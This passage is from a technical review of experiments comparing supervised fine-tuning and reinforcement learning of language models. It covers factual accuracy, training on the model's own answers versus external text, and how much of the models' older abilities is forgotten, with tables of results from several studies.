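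The best results came from human-written answers after a filter removed claims the model seemed not to know. Refusals may explain part of the recall filter's lead, but not the probability filter's. Developers can therefore get the benefit without using the model's own text. The benefit seems to depend on whether the model knows the claims, which authorship does not reliably indicate.

Replacing human answers with the model's own text also did not make it refuse unanswerable questions more often. After FLAME's SFT step, Qwen3-4B refused 43.9% of the questions about invented concepts in UnknownBench, the same share as after SFT on human answers.

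### Separating the source from what the model believes

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, varied the source of the training text and the filter separately. They used three small chat models and three kinds of writing: biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. The external text came from Wikipedia articles on each subject. The self-generated text was ten answers per subject from the model being trained.

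Newman and colleagues split all the text into single claims and applied one of these filters:

- The document filter kept claims that the Wikipedia article supports. Claims taken from Wikipedia passed automatically.
- The belief filter used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is supported. Newman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled claims about other subjects and treat its output as what the model believes.
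- The random filter, which they applied only to own text, kept claims regardless of truth or belief.

They kept the same number of claims per subject for each source and filter, so that no model learned to score well just by writing less. Llama 3 8B then turned the claims from both sources back into paragraphs. The Wikipedia text therefore had human-written facts in Llama 3 8B's wording, which removed much of the difference in style between the sources.

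The table gives the percentage of claims in the trained models' answers that the Wikipedia article supports.

| Subject | Model | Wikipedia, all claims | Wikipedia, belief filter | Own, random filter | Own, document filter | Own, belief filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral 7B | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies | Gemma 7B | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
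| Biographies | Llama-2 7B | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots | Mistral 7B | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots | Gemma 7B | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots | Llama-2 7B | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms | Mistral 7B | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms | Gemma 7B | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms | Llama-2 7B | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

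Newman and colleagues report that training on a model's own text scores 4 to 33 points higher than training on Wikipedia text. The model's text in that comparison had passed the document filter, so the gain includes the benefit of fact-checking. The random filter gives a better estimate of the effect of the source alone. Replacing Wikipedia claims with randomly kept claims from the model changed the score by between −15.7 points (Mistral on medical terms) and +24.7 points (Llama-2 on plots). The score rose in six cases and fell in three.

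Random own text still did surprisingly well. Before this training, Wikipedia supported only 25% to 32% of the claims in the models' biographies, 14% to 47% in their plot summaries and 33% to 44% in their medical explanations. Some unsupported claims may be true, since one article doesn't contain everything. Even so, the models' own text must have been far less accurate than Wikipedia, yet training on it often produced the more factual model. Refusals explain part of this in at least one case, since Mistral refused 66.5% of the plot prompts after training on random own text and 29.5% after training on Wikipedia. They explain less of Llama-2's larger gain on plots, where the refusal rates were 11.4% and 6.5%.

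The belief filter had a much more consistent effect. On Wikipedia text, it raised the score by 6 to 30 points in all eight cases that produced a result. In the ninth, Llama-2 on biographies, the probe rejected every Wikipedia claim, so there was nothing to train on. On the models' own text, the belief filter beat the random filter by 9 to 28 points in all nine cases. The Wikipedia result is especially useful because the filter keeps only the claims the model seems to believe, while their source and truth stay the same.

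The belief filter also beat the document filter on the models' own text in every case, though by only 0.1 points for Llama-2 on plots. Yet the text it produced was less accurate, since 14% to 37% of the claims it kept had no support in the Wikipedia article, whereas the document filter by definition kept no such claims. Accuracy still matters, because the document filter did far better than the random one. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, the document filter was narrowly ahead of the belief filter for both models that Newman and colleagues tested (72.9% against 71.0% for Mistral, and 65.8% against 64.8% for Llama-2).

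After both texts had passed the belief filter, the model's own text still led by 5 to 22 points in the eight cases with both results. If belief were the whole explanation, the filter would have removed that lead. The lead could be a real advantage of own text, for example because the probe misses some Wikipedia claims that the model doesn't know. It could also come from a difference in training. Newman and colleagues had ten of the model's own texts per subject and only one from Wikipedia, so they trained on Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, unknown facts did their damage late in training, so the extra steps could have made Wikipedia text look worse than it is.

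The belief filter also favours vague claims. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, it kept "Raumer published books" and "Raumer was born in Germany", while only the document filter kept the claim that Raumer became a professor at the University of Halle. Keeping the number of claims equal therefore doesn't make them equally informative. After training on its own belief-filtered text, Mistral sometimes wrote biographies such as "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." In a sample of 100 of its biographies, two raters both gave the top mark for detail to only 37%. Some of the improvement in factuality thus comes from claims that are hard to get wrong.

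Models could also apply what they had learned to a different subject. Mistral's score on biographies rose from 29.6 to 68.6 after training only on its own belief-filtered plot summaries. It had learned to answer more cautiously rather than learning new facts about the people in the biography test, since plot summaries teach a model almost nothing about them. Its biographies shrank from 63 claims to 14, and it refused 44.5% of the prompts.

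## Experiments that keep the questions and change the method step by step

Besides training on answers the model wrote itself, RL differs from SFT in that the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and training makes the low-scoring ones less likely. Several studies add these elements to SFT one at a time while keeping the training questions the same. Unfamiliar questions therefore can't explain the differences between methods, although unfamiliar answers still can. The studies count only correct answers, so they measure how well a model recalls facts, not how often it states something false or declines to answer.

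### Adding one element at a time

Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen3-8B, alongside their tests of released instruct and reasoning models. For 5,000 PopQA questions, they counted how often the subject and answer appear close together in Dolma, a large public collection of pre-training text. They trained on questions whose subject and answer never appear together and tested on questions where the two appear together more than 100 times. They kept only questions that Qwen3-8B had got wrong in all three attempts.

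The 731 training questions ask for directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while the 208 test questions ask for other things, such as composers, fathers and capital cities. Training therefore doesn't supply the test answers. If the score rises, the model has probably become better at producing facts that appeared many times in its earlier training data.

In the table, the numbers of correct answers follow from the published percentages.

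| Method | Training answers | New samples | Pushes down wrong answers? | Correct test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | from the dataset | – | no | 2 (0.96%) |
| Static RFT | own, correct only | once, before training | no | 5 (2.40%) |
| Iterated RFT | own, correct only | every batch | no | 20 (9.62%) |
| Offline GRPO | own, right and wrong | once, before training | yes | 7 (3.37%) |
| GRPO, refreshed each epoch | own, right and wrong | once per pass over the data | yes | 16 (7.69%) |
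| Online GRPO | own, right and wrong | every update | yes | 21 (10.1%) |

Online GRPO beats SFT by 9.1 points, or 19 questions. Replacing the dataset's answers with the model's own correct ones adds 1.4 points. Sampling new answers throughout training adds another 7.2, and training against wrong answers, as GRPO does, adds the last 0.5. If training against wrong answers is added before the repeated sampling, it adds 1.0 points and the sampling adds 6.7. The order hardly matters here, though it made a large difference in the FLAME pilot.

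The data therefore accounts for about 16% of the gap if "data" means only who wrote the answers, and about 95% if it also covers when the model wrote them. Iterated RFT still uses the SFT loss and never penalises a wrong answer, so in this setting a developer could have got nearly all of RL's gain from SFT, provided the model kept writing new answers to train on.

The benefit of repeated sampling may come partly from having more examples. Qwen3-8B had failed every training question three times, so static RFT probably had few correct answers to train on and had to reuse them. In iterated RFT, the model can solve more of the questions as it improves, and its new correct answers join the training data.

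Only the repeated-sampling step has an effect distinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 11.5 points. The interval for switching to the model's own answers is −1.0 to 3.9. For the final step it is −3.9 to 4.8, so the push against wrong answers could account for as much as half of the 9.1-point gap. These intervals allow for luck in the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

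Some details of the set-up favour RL over SFT. Zhang and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the highest reward in short RL runs, then used it for every method. The reward also gave full marks to any response of up to 10,000 tokens that contained an accepted answer, so a model could get full marks by mentioning several candidates. The SFT targets were bare answers, while the model's own responses could include an explanation. The comparison between iterated RFT and online GRPO is fairer, because both learned from the model's own full responses.

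The untrained model scores zero on the test because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the questions. It might have answered some of them correctly on a fourth attempt, so the 10.1% can't all be attributed to training. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar gap, scoring 0.64% after SFT and 7.05% after online GRPO.

### Three model families and a different result

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with ordinary question sets. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and told the models to answer with a single name or phrase and no reasoning. The training sets had 10,000 questions each for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 5,000 for PopQA. They removed any test question about the same fact as a training question, which left 3,300 test questions for Natural Questions.

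Their RFT was iterated, so the comparison doesn't include a version with static samples. The last two columns of the table split the gap between SFT and GRPO.

| Questions | Model | Untrained | SFT | Iterated RFT | GRPO | SFT to RFT | RFT to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama | 30.15% | 29.45% | 36.70% | 46.39% | +7.3 | +9.7 |
| Natural Questions | OLMo | 22.79% | 25.39% | 25.33% | 36.91% | −0.1 | +11.6 |
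| Natural Questions | Qwen | 21.42% | 23.67% | 27.03% | 34.12% | +3.4 | +7.1 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 63.54% | 62.35% | 65.21% | 69.89% | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| TriviaQA | OLMo | 54.86% | 57.67% | 59.63% | 65.85% | +2.0 | +6.2 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 49.39% | 51.79% | 53.65% | 59.94% | +1.9 | +6.3 |
| PopQA | Llama | 23.52% | 29.52% | 27.75% | 31.44% | −1.8 | +3.7 |
| PopQA | OLMo | 21.07% | 25.74% | 25.93% | 27.48% | +0.2 | +1.6 |
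| PopQA | Qwen | 16.96% | 22.07% | 21.16% | 22.27% | −0.9 | +1.1 |

On Natural Questions, training on the model's own correct answers (RFT) explains 43% of the gap for Llama, 32% for Qwen and none of it for OLMo. The rest of the gap closes only when GRPO replaces RFT. Yang and colleagues conclude that training needs both fresh samples and a signal against wrong answers. DPO also penalised wrong answers, but it used fixed pairs of the dataset's answer and the model's most common wrong one. It raised accuracy on Natural Questions by only 0.3 to 1.5 points over the untrained models.

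RL has much less of an advantage on PopQA, where SFT comes within 2 points of it for every model and within 0.2 for Qwen. This is surprising because SFT barely improved Zhang and colleagues' model on PopQA. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues split PopQA at random, so the training and test questions cover the same kinds of fact. SFT can then teach the model what sort of answer to give to a question about genre or occupation. Zhang and colleagues put different kinds of fact in the two sets, so SFT couldn't help in that way.

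The choice of grader made a bigger difference than the choice between RFT and GRPO. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches instead, GRPO reached 32.1% on Natural Questions for Llama, 24.2% for OLMo and 25.1% for Qwen, all lower than the scores of iterated RFT with the judge.

The same judge also scored the tests, which may have exaggerated the gains over the untrained models. Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that the humans rejected, but it rejected 11 of the 56 answers the humans marked correct before RL and only 5 of the 64 after. Accuracy in this small sample rose by 14 points according to the judge and by 8 according to the humans. Some of RL's gain may therefore come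 from phrasing answers in a way the judge accepts. SFT and RFT can teach that phrasing too, so the comparisons between trained models are probably more reliable.

We also can't tell from these scores whether RL reduced false answers. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 16 points. If Llama never declined a question, its false answers fell by the same amount. But if it declined more than 16% of the questions before RL and none afterwards, its false answers increased. Refusals and false answers both received a reward of 0, so declining never scored higher than answering.

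Yang and colleagues found similar gains with PPO, another RL algorithm, and with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Training on one question set also raised accuracy on the others, apart from SimpleQA, a very hard set on which no method helped much. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains from a version of this method. They trained two Qwen models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and included some retrieved facts in the prompt. Accuracy on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA changed by between −0.2 and +1.2 points. The gains may have been smaller because models that are given facts during training have less need to improve their own recall.

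### Why the two experiments might disagree

Replacing iterated RFT with GRPO added half a point in one experiment and 7 to 12 points on Natural Questions in the other. The smaller gain is more plausible mathematically, because with a reward of 1 or 0, imitating every correct answer from constantly refreshed samples gives the same average update as basic RL. Zhang and colleagues' iterated RFT comes close to this procedure, since it samples new answers for each batch.

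Yang and colleagues refreshed the training data far less often for RFT than for GRPO. In each round of RFT, the model wrote five answers to every training question, and they kept one correct answer per question and trained on the collection once. They ran at most 15 rounds. GRPO sampled new answers for every batch of 128 questions, or about 625 times for Natural Questions. The difference between RFT and GRPO in the table therefore includes the effect of fresher samples as well as the effect of training against wrong answers. This version of RFT was also unstable, and on Llama its accuracy peaked and then collapsed.

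Easy questions may also have made RFT less effective. Suppose the model answers one question correctly five times out of five and another only once. RFT trains on one correct answer to each. GRPO gets no training signal from the first question, because all the rewards are equal. On the second, it gives the correct answer a score of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5. RFT did not have this problem in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the model had failed every question at the start.

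*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, argues that this hidden filter, which favours questions the model sometimes gets right, is the main source of RL's advantage. If so, SFT on the same selection of questions should do about as well as RL.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested that prediction on counting problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. The problems involve no factual recall, but the comparison is unusually careful. For each training set, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for static RFT but used a single recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is an unlikely explanation for the results. One training set consisted of 73 problems that the model sometimes solved. After training on it, the models had these scores on 300 separate test problems:

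| Method | Times the model wrote new samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 67.3% |
| Static RFT | 1 | 66.9% |
| Iterated RFT | 3 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 77.8% |

Selecting these problems did not help static RFT, which scored 69.6% on the same test after training on the full set of 100. However, the selection only partly copied GRPO's filter, because RFT kept every correct sample and most of its training data still came from the problems the model solved most often. In the full set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples came from them.

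Three rounds of sampling closed about 30% of the gap between static RFT and GRPO, an improvement of 3.2 points, though rerunning the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry notes that in earlier studies where filtered SFT performed about as well as GRPO, the model generated new samples at every iteration.

Other tasks provide evidence for both sides. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason more briefly by SFT on its own correct and sufficiently short answers. The reasoning became much shorter and accuracy held up when the model generated new samples at every step, but the reasoning shortened less and accuracy fell substantially when it did so only once every 50 steps. This supports the idea that 15 rounds of RFT may not be enough.

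*Aletheia* (2026) instead supports Yang and colleagues. It trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge computer code. At every model size, a method that used partly outdated samples but also learned from wrong answers beat one that used fully fresh samples but learned only from correct answers. The benefit of fresh samples also shrank as the models grew.

### What changes when the model can reason

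The two factual experiments also differ in whether the model could write anything before its answer. Zhang and colleagues allowed long responses, while Yang and colleagues asked for a bare name or phrase. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning consistently increases the chance that at least one of several samples contains the right answer, even for simple factual questions. With reasoning, a correct sample can include steps that lead to the fact, such as recalling related works before naming a composer, and the model can learn from RFT to use similar steps for other facts. A bare name contains no such steps, so the model may learn less from RFT in that setting, and the signal from wrong answers may matter more. This is a guess, because neither study ran the same comparison in both settings.

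Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, show how much reasoning can distort a comparison. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on TriviaQA. These are the shares of questions it answered correctly:

| Version | Reasoning? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's answers | no | 26.3% |
| Untrained | no | 45.2% |
| Untrained | yes | 60.1% |
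| SFT on its own correct reasoning, sampled once | yes | 63.8% |
| Online RL | yes | 70.0% |

RL scores 43.7 points higher than ordinary SFT. Switching SFT to the model's own answers appears to account for 37.5 of those points, or 86%, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. But most of the 37.5 points have little to do with learning from those answers. About 19 only undo the damage that ordinary SFT did to the model when it answers without reasoning, and another 15 come from letting it reason again. Compared with the untrained model when it reasons, SFT on a fixed set of the model's own answers adds 3.7 points, and RL adds another 6.2.

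This comparison also can't separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of penalizing wrong answers, because it doesn't include iterated RFT. Static RFT did better relative to RL here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, probably because the model could already answer most TriviaQA questions and so had plenty of correct reasoning to learn from.

The size of the gain also depends on how answers are scored. For the reasoning models, Ma and Hewitt had another model extract a single answer from each response, because a model could otherwise score well by listing many guesses. RL raised accuracy on this measure by 9.9 points, while the share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. Much of the larger gain came from a change in wording, which the reward encouraged by giving full marks for an exact match and half marks for an answer that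 only contained the reference.

After RL, the reasoning didn't look noticeably better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model raised Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility in its reasoning, then answered "Abdul Hamid". The RL model immediately named Rudyard Kipling. In many such cases, the RL model just reached the right name sooner, so RL may have improved access to facts without teaching a recognisable method for finding them.

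These differences make it hard to say how much of the gain comes from the push against wrong answers. The 7 to 12 points on Natural Questions probably overstate its effect, because GRPO also had much fresher samples. The half-point difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is too imprecise to rule out an effect. Running iterated RFT on Natural Questions with new samples for every batch would largely show how much the push contributes.

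### Learning from questions the model never got right

Yang and colleagues also asked which training questions produce RL's gain. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each question in Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They then ran RL on separate groups of questions, cut to equal size, and measured how much of the gain from the full training set each group recovered. The figures are averages over the three models and two question sets.

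| Correct answers out of 128 before RL | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions that the model never answered correctly made up only about 18% of the training data, yet they were the most useful group. The percentages add up to more than 100 because each comes from a separate training run. Yang and colleagues didn't test a random group of the same size, so some of the 83% may come from things that almost any training questions would teach, such as the expected form of an answer. Training on a mixture of questions the model never answered correctly and questions it answered correctly 3 to 64 times recovered the whole gain.

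RL can learn from a question that the model got wrong in all 128 samples, because the probability of a right answer may be small but not zero. Suppose that probability is 0.002, as in the museum example. The model then has a 77% chance of getting all 128 samples wrong. During training, it answers each question 40 times, five times in each of eight passes over the data. Even if its probability never rises, it will get about 8% of such questions right at least once, or roughly 140 out of 1,800. Each success gets a score of +2, which makes another success more likely. Yang and colleagues observed this pattern, with rewards that started close to zero and rose steadily.

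The benefit also extended to facts outside the training set. Among Natural Questions test items that the models got wrong before RL, RL corrected 6% to 13% of those with no correct answer in 128 samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct answers, and about 84% of those with 65 or more. Although the most useful training questions were ones the model never got right, the test questions RL was most likely to fix were ones it already answered correctly in many samples. After RL, one or two samples included the right answer about as often as 16 or 32 samples had before. With 256 samples, the original models did nearly as well as the RL-trained ones. Most of the gain therefore came from raising the probability of correct answers the models could already produce, not from adding new facts.

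This is a problem for a simple familiarity account, in which RL does better because it trains on facts the model already knows. If so, the questions with 65 or more correct answers should have been the most useful, and those the model never answered correctly should have been useless or harmful. The 170-answer SLiCK test would probably classify most of the never-answered questions as unknown facts. Long SFT on unknown facts did more damage than SFT on any other category, yet most of RL's gain came from training on similar questions.

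A defender of the account can reply that familiarity is a property of the training answers, not the questions. Even on a never-answered question, RL reinforces only the model's own outputs. On this view, repeated sampling picks out only the facts that the model had learned but rarely output.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, provide some support for this reply. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models, and trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model's activations can therefore contain information about a fact that doesn't appear in its answers.

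The model may also have known the answers to some never-answered questions before RL. The judge rejected about a fifth of the correct answers in the sample from before RL, so a model could repeatedly give a right answer in a form that the judge didn't accept. RL on those questions would teach it how to phrase the answer. Other successes could be lucky guesses, which RL reinforces just as readily.

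The reply is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test. If a fact counts as known whenever RL eventually finds it, nobody can tell in advance which training questions are familiar. The reply also doesn't explain why GRPO beat iterated RFT on Natural Questions, since both reinforced only correct answers that the model had written. A more direct test would use SFT to train a fresh copy of the model on the dataset's answers to the never-answered questions that RL eventually solved. If the defender is right, this should do little harm, and SFT on the answers that RL never found should do much more harm.

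## Experiments on what a model forgets when it learns a task

Even when external text contains no facts unknown to the model, its wording can differ from the model's own. A contractor's sentence about the museum's town, for example, may use wording the model would never produce. If training on such wording also harms the model, removing the unknown facts will not remove all of the harm.

Researchers can test what a model forgets by training it on a task that teaches few or no facts, such as arithmetic, and then checking its other abilities. They call a severe loss of existing abilities catastrophic forgetting.

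### Correct answers that still do damage

Chen and colleagues trained four chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separately on three tasks: following precise instructions, answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and solving Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, as well as on mathematics problems and two safety tests.

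For SFT, the larger model Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE is a simpler RL algorithm than GRPO. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model | Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
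|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

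Countdown gives the clearest evidence, because its solutions contain no facts about the world. SFT on correct solutions still lowered Llama's score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO improved its Countdown score more than twice as much without lowering its score on other tasks, so GRPO did not avoid forgetting by teaching the model less. The evidence from the other two tasks is less clear, because the larger model's answers may include facts that are new to the smaller one.

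Some of the damage may be to the form of the model's answers rather than its knowledge. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. After SFT, the model probably answers ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles. That makes it useless for conversation, but it doesn't show that the model has lost facts or makes up more false claims.

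### Fresh samples, the KL penalty and the scores

GRPO differs from SFT in where its training text comes from, its KL penalty, and how it scores each answer against the rest of its group. Chen and colleagues examined these differences separately.

Removing the KL penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests why the penalty may offer little protection. Developers usually calculate it on prompts from the new task, so it protects older abilities only if those prompts are similar enough to the old ones.

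REINFORCE removes the comparison within a group, so with a reward of 1 or 0 it amounts to RFT with fresh samples at every step. It forgot far less than SFT, but it often learned less too, which may explain part of the difference. Qwen on Countdown is a fairer comparison because REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT there (11.9 points against 10.4) and lost nothing elsewhere, while SFT lost 29.2 points.

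The researchers also trained models by static RFT, sampling five answers per question. The table shows the average loss on other tasks for the two smaller models.

| Model | Training answers | Instructions | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | larger model's | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | own, static | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | own, fresh (GRPO) | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
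| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | larger model's | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | own, static | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | own, fresh (GRPO) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training on the model's own static answers did less harm than training on the larger model's answers in three cases and more harm in the other three. The average loss over all six was 21.2 points with the larger model's answers, 17.2 with the model's own static answers and 0.6 with GRPO. Changing only who wrote the answers therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between training on the larger model's answers and GRPO.

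Refreshing the answers made a much bigger difference. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT on the correct ones reached about the same accuracy as SFT on the larger model's answers, or higher, with little or no forgetting. The researchers tested this only on instructions and general knowledge. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO. The PopQA experiment on Qwen3-8B had a similar pattern.

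A likely reason is that a fixed set of the model's own answers matches what it would write only at the start of training. SFT keeps raising the probability of the same few texts, which teaches the model their exact wording. When the model writes new answers throughout training, the updates towards different correct wordings mostly cancel out.

### How much depends on the learning rate

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects forgetting. Chen and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for the two small models than for the larger ones. A lower rate reduced forgetting under static RFT, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs.

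Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, challenge the idea that training a model on its own text protects it from forgetting. They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either model can write the training text without changing the objective. The students' average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. It made little difference at either rate which model wrote the text.

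This is good evidence that sampling from the model doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. It is weaker evidence against the results for RL and RFT, because the teacher sets the target for every token, even in text the student wrote. The student moves towards the same teacher in both conditions, whereas in RL and RFT the model moves towards its own correct answers. The students were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

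*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) supports this distinction with a proof about self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt. The model can move further from its starting point than necessary to reach the same success rate, even though it generates its own training text.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model, regardless of the algorithm. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry, and the researchers kept one correct answer per question. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty.

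The researchers trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) under different settings, then compared the best combinations of new-task accuracy and scores on older tests that each method achieved. As RL models improved on the new task, their scores on older tests hardly changed. SFT models lost older abilities as they improved, most of all in mathematics. The learning rates for SFT and RL covered similar ranges, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the difference. With SFT on the chemistry questions, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters had the same trade-off between new-task accuracy and older abilities.

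Training many language models to completion takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task. They first trained a small network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Then they trained it further on the digits alone, where it only had to distinguish even from odd. For a picture of a 4, any even label, such as "0" or "8", counted as correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

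In the toy task, a simple curve based on KL(starting model ‖ trained model), calculated on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same measure accounted for 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes was a much poorer predictor, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation in the toy task.

The researchers then tested whether SFT could cause as little forgetting as RL if its targets required as little change as possible. One ordinary SFT dataset labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". The minimal-change dataset kept the relative probabilities that the starting network gave to the correct labels. For example, if the network gave each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and the odd labels a total of 0.10, the new target gave each even label 0.20. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, while SFT on the ordinary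 labels caused more, so the choice of targets mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL.

In a language model, sampling answers from the starting model and keeping the correct ones would produce the same kind of target. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtering gives the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. But this method is static RFT, and models trained this way forgot heavily in the Llama and Qwen experiments. The two results are probably compatible, because a network can learn a distribution over ten labels from many images, but five written answers per question are a tiny sample of what a language model might say, and SFT can fit their exact words.

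Chen and colleagues also question how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their two small models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. After training on general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 with a static set of its own answers and 9.2 with the larger model's answers, yet it lost more on other tasks with its own answers (14.0 points against 11.9). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found a similar exception using another measure of distance. Two models had moved almost equally far, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. Distance helps to explain why RL causes less forgetting, but the direction of the change must matter too.

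### Whether the reward protects old abilities

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute more of RL's advantage to how it uses the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in turn. With SFT, average accuracy on these tasks ended 10.4 points below its peak, compared with 2.3 points for GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT and rose to 48.3% after GRPO.

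Their original analysis estimates the expected damage from an RL update as the damage from an SFT update multiplied by the variance of the reward. If the model answers correctly with probability p, and the reward is 1 or 0, that variance is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. However, the calculation only subtracts a baseline from the reward, while GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance factor for any group with both right and wrong answers. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward still provide no training signal in GRPO, and a 2026 revision of the paper emphasises this kind of selection. On that account, RL causes less forgetting because it trains mainly on questions the model can already sometimes answer correctly.

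The experiments with simpler RL algorithms count against the original explanation. Models trained with REINFORCE forgot little, even though REINFORCE doesn't compare answers within a group. In the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model to imitate only correct answers it had just generated preserved older abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a method similar to DPO, also learns from wrong answers, but it caused about as much forgetting as SFT when all the answers came from outside the model. Learning from wrong answers therefore doesn't explain why models kept their older abilities.

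Selecting questions doesn't seem to be enough to limit forgetting either. Static RFT also leaves out questions that the model never answers correctly, but the model still forgot heavily. When Lai and colleagues removed such questions before RL, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Their main comparison used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL, which may have exaggerated the difference between the methods.

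### How correct answers can cause errors through style

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how wording alone could cause forgetting. It analyses a linear classifier, not a language model. The correct answer to each question has one of two meanings, such as yes or no, and the classifier can express each meaning in several ways. The teacher always gives the correct meaning but uses some expressions more often than others.

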